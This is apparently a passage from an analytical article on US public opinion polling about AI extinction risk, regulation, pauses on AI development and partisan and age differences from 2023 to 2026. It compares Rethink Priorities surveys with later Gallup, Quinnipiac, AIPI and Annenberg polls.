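On 2–3 June 2023, seven weeks after the first survey, Elsey and Moss polled another 2,407 US adults, again recruiting on Prolific and adjusting the results with MRP. They asked about a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), signed by prominent AI researchers and executives, that called for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities estimated that 58% of adults supported the statement and 22% opposed it. Asked whether they agreed with it, 59% agreed and 26% disagreed.

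The CAIS statement doesn't propose a policy. Elsey and Moss warned that people who agreed with it might still reject a particular policy, and that others might support one without thinking AI is as serious a risk as a pandemic.

They also asked for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, the median was 15% and the mean was 26%, while 13% of people said there was no chance. AI Impacts noted that another survey had found a median of 1%. It argued that people's true estimate must be well below 15%, because people considered several other risks bigger.

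To learn why people disagreed with the CAIS statement, David Moss and Willem Sleegers put it to a new sample and asked respondents to explain their answers. They sorted the objections by theme. The most common, from 36% of those who disagreed, was that other problems mattered more, and many of these people mentioned climate change. Another 23% didn't believe AI would cause extinction, and 22% said it was not a threat yet. Only 3% dismissed the idea as science fiction. The 7.9% given for "not yet" in Rethink Priorities' press release counts only people who also mentioned other priorities.

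The statement made the main objection more likely by naming pandemics and nuclear war. Someone can rank AI below nuclear war as a risk and still want a federal agency to regulate AI. The explanations may also be rationalisations, as Moss and Sleegers acknowledged.

### Worry about AI since April 2023

In three later surveys, Rethink Priorities repeated the April question about how much people worry about AI in their daily lives. The last two were waves of Pulse, its large tracking survey of US adults.

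| Survey | Not at all | Not at all or only a little | A fair amount | A lot or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 27% | 72% | 21% | 7% |
| June 2023 | 24% | 68% | 24% | 8% |
| July–September 2024 | 19% | 60% | 27% | 14% |
| February–April 2025 | 19% | 56% | 29% | 15% |

Some figures in the table come from adding or subtracting the published percentages, so rows may not sum to exactly 100%.

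To summarise the change, Rethink Priorities used a measure called probability of superiority, which was 0.59 for early 2025 compared with April 2023. It is the chance that a random person from one survey worries more than a random person from the other, counting ties as half:

probability of superiority = (pairs in which the later person worries more + half of the tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

A value of 0.5 means no overall difference. The table's percentages reproduce the published figure if "a lot or more" counts as a single answer. The person from 2025 worries more in 44.8% of pairs, the two give the same answer in 28.9%, and the person from 2023 worries more in 26.3%. Adding half the ties to the 44.8% gives 59.3%.

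Rethink Priorities also said the result meant that 57–59% of adults would report more worry in 2025 than in 2023. This overstates the result, because the figure includes half the ties. The figure also compares different people, so it can't show how many individuals became more worried.

Most of the increase came between June 2023 and summer 2024. The comparison between the two Pulse waves gave only 0.51, and Rethink Priorities thought worry might be levelling off. It planned to check this in a third wave later in 2025.

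Three other organisations have repeated questions about AI into 2026, with differing results. Pew Research Center (2026) found that the share of adults more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. Rethink Priorities' April 2023 survey took place during this rapid rise. The share has since stayed between 50% and 52%, and was 52% in June 2026. Pew's later figures are compatible with the rise in worry, because someone already more concerned than excited can become much more worried without changing their answer.

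The other two organisations asked about harm, and both found opinion more negative than in 2025. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that 55% of people polled by Quinnipiac University in March 2026 expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points in a year. The figure was 53% in September, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If worry did level off in early 2025, these results are a reason to doubt that it stayed level.

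The two polls also help explain why Monmouth University and Rethink Priorities found such different levels of optimism in 2023. In Gallup's 2026 poll, 9% of respondents said AI did more good than harm, the same share as in Monmouth's poll, and 52% chose "equal amounts". Quinnipiac reported no such middle group, and 34% of its respondents expected more good. The questions differ in other ways, but the share of optimists seems to depend heavily on whether people can choose a middle answer. But in both 2026 polls, more people expected harm than good, the opposite of what Rethink Priorities had found.

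### How advocates and researchers used the survey

Rethink Priorities promoted its three 2023 studies together in a press release on 28 September 2023. The release reported the 70% as the share who thought AI should be regulated, without mentioning the federal agency or the comparison with the FDA, so readers could have taken the figure as support for any kind of regulation. The release did include results less helpful to advocates of regulation, such as the low level of daily worry.

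The same month, AI Impacts included the pause result in its summary of about 28 polls from that year. It noted that respondents had read arguments on both sides and concluded that most people supported a pause on some AI development but not a ban. It also warned that several pollsters, including Rethink Priorities, might have agendas.

The results also came up in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion about whether asking for a pause was politically worse than asking for regulation. A commenter who called the April figures "our results", and so presumably worked on the survey, agreed that regulation might be easier to advocate, but thought the difference was smaller than people might think and would depend on the details of each proposal.

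Support exceeded opposition by 49 percentage points for regulation and 26 for a pause, but only the pause question included an opposing argument and a neutral answer. The survey also did not ask respondents to choose between regulation and a pause.

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an advocacy group that favours caution about AI, later did ask people to choose. It polled 1,007 likely voters online on 10–11 June 2026 (*AI Toplines*, 2026). In its questions, the ban would make it illegal to build systems more powerful than existing ones until research had proved them safe, and the guardrails would be mandatory safety and security measures.

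| Choice offered | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| Guardrails or temporary ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |

Regulation was clearly more popular, but most voters also preferred a temporary ban to no regulation. The wording probably increased support for the guardrails, since respondents read that these would stop AI from evading human control or being used to make bioweapons. The ban was also stricter than the six-month pause proposed in the pause letter.

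Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll offered four options for the pace of AI development: 30% of respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Many people who support a pause when they can only support or oppose it may therefore prefer a slowdown.

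### Later questions about a pause

Polls on a pause since April 2023 appear to show support growing. The last column is calculated from the published percentages.

| Poll | Proposal | Support | Oppose | Support among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsey and Moss, April 2023 | Pause on some kinds of AI research | 51% | 25% | 67% |
| AIPI, 2023 | "Legally enforced pause" on advanced AI research | 49% | 25% | 66% |
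| Verasight, July–August 2025 | Temporary pause on AI that can outperform people at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place | 67% | 16% | 80% |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Temporary pause on advanced AI and permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% | 25% | 73% |

These polls don't form a trend, because each one asked about a different proposal. AIPI asked about a pause with the force of law, which Elsey and Moss's question did not mention. The polling company Verasight, which paid for its own survey of 1,509 adults, told respondents that "some experts" had proposed the pause. The question gave no opposing view, as Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* shows. It also tied the pause to stronger regulations, which may have drawn support from people who mainly wanted regulation.

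Verasight's wording is closer to YouGov's original question from April 2023, which also included only the case for a pause. YouGov found 69% and then 61% support that month, so Verasight's 67% is not evidence that support grew over the next two years.

The September 2026 poll was about a bill from two progressives, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. They announced it on 3 September, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Data for Progress released its poll of more than 1,300 likely voters on 9 September. PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) dates the formal unveiling to 23 September.

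The 68% is hard to interpret because respondents gave a single answer to two proposals, a pause and a permanent ban. The progressive news site Common Dreams reported the result but paraphrased the question, so it is unclear whether respondents saw any arguments against the bill. They may also have pictured something more extreme than the bill covers. Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include systems that merely match human performance across a broad range of tasks.

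### Regulation and the comparison with drugs

In its June 2026 poll, AIPI also asked likely voters a question similar to the one on FDA-style regulation. It told them that some officials feared red tape, while others thought the most advanced models might need a safety review like the one for new drugs. A formal government review before wide release was preferred by 68%, while 20% preferred "light-touch oversight", in which companies would mostly test their own models. Among those who took a side, 77% chose the review, the same share that supported FDA-style regulation in April 2023.

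The match gives some support to the April estimate, particularly because AIPI's question included an argument against regulation. But AIPI's question mentioned neither the FDA nor a federal agency, and it limited the review to the most advanced models. The poll also used an opt-in sample, so the match doesn't rule out that opt-in samples overstate support for regulation.

Surveys with randomly recruited panels avoid that problem. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,320 adults from such a panel between 16 June and 19 July. It found that 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, 22% about the right amount and 8% too much. The "too little" share had been 65% in February and March, a difference that could be due to chance. On a question that the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) repeated, the share saying the government was not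 doing enough rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026.

These questions measure dissatisfaction with what the government has done, which depends on current policy as well as on how much regulation people want. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* has a question closer to the April one. In August 2026, 59% wanted strict regulation because of AI's potential risks, while 25% preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation. Quinnipiac found higher support when it offered no alternative. In that poll, 86% would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% would not.

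The Annenberg survey also offers some evidence on whether people hold lasting opinions about AI, because 1,241 of its respondents had taken part in the previous wave, about four months earlier. The correlation between their answers in the two waves was 0.64 for AI's expected effect on the country and 0.55 for building data centres nearby. Both are higher than the 0.3 to 0.5 that Philip Converse found in the 1950s, though his interviews were two years apart. So by 2026, many people's views on AI were at least fairly stable over a few months. They may not have been in April 2023, when far fewer people had experience of the technology.

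### Differences between groups

The party difference on regulation has reappeared. In the Annenberg survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little. When AIPI asked about drug-style review, 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans chose it.

In an exception from the same AIPI poll, 66% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats supported a formal safety review when the question described it as something "some White House officials" were considering. Republicans may be more open to regulation when it comes from a Republican administration, although the two questions differed in other ways too.

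In April 2023 the parties did not clearly differ on a pause. More recent polls on slowing or stopping AI do show a difference:

- Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported on a survey of 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel on 24–28 September. In it, 64% said AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans.
- In the Data for Progress poll, 72% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans supported the Sanders-Casar bill.
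- In AIPI's poll, 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans preferred a temporary ban to no regulation.

None of these questions repeats the April one, so they can't prove that a gap opened after 2023, though political changes since then could have opened one. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) noted in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that President Trump had argued against slowing AI because of competition with China. Even so, majorities of Republicans took the more cautious position in all three polls.

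Age differences have changed more. In June 2023, adults aged 18 to 24 were the most opposed to the CAIS statement, and in early 2025 people aged 65 and over still agreed most with statements about AI's risks. But Gallup found that the share of adults under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026, eight points above the figure for all adults. In the Annenberg survey, 47% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. The two groups barely differed on regulation, with 74% of the younger group and 70% of the older group saying the government had done too little. Older people may no longer be the strongest supporters of a pause.

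There is less evidence on sex. In the 2025 Pulse survey, women worried more than men about AI, agreed more with statements about its risks and were less in favour of speeding it up. This fits the pattern in the April 2023 survey, but the Pulse questions were about attitudes, not policies.

### AI in the 2026 midterm campaign

In 2023, AI Impacts found that fewer than 1% of Americans named AI as the most important political issue. By the 2026 midterm campaign, candidates were talking about AI, but often about data centres rather than a pause on training. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reported in August that candidates of both parties had been quicker to back a pause on building data centres than Democratic presidential hopefuls had been to back a pause on AI. Mike Rogers, Michigan's Republican Senate nominee, supported a one-year moratorium on new data centres.

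Voters' opinions on data centres also changed faster than their opinions on regulation. In the Annenberg surveys, opposition to new local centres rose from 49% to 61% in about four months.

Concern about AI did not clearly favour either party. In the September survey that Labow reported, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. All of these figures predate the election, so they can't show whether AI changed how people voted.
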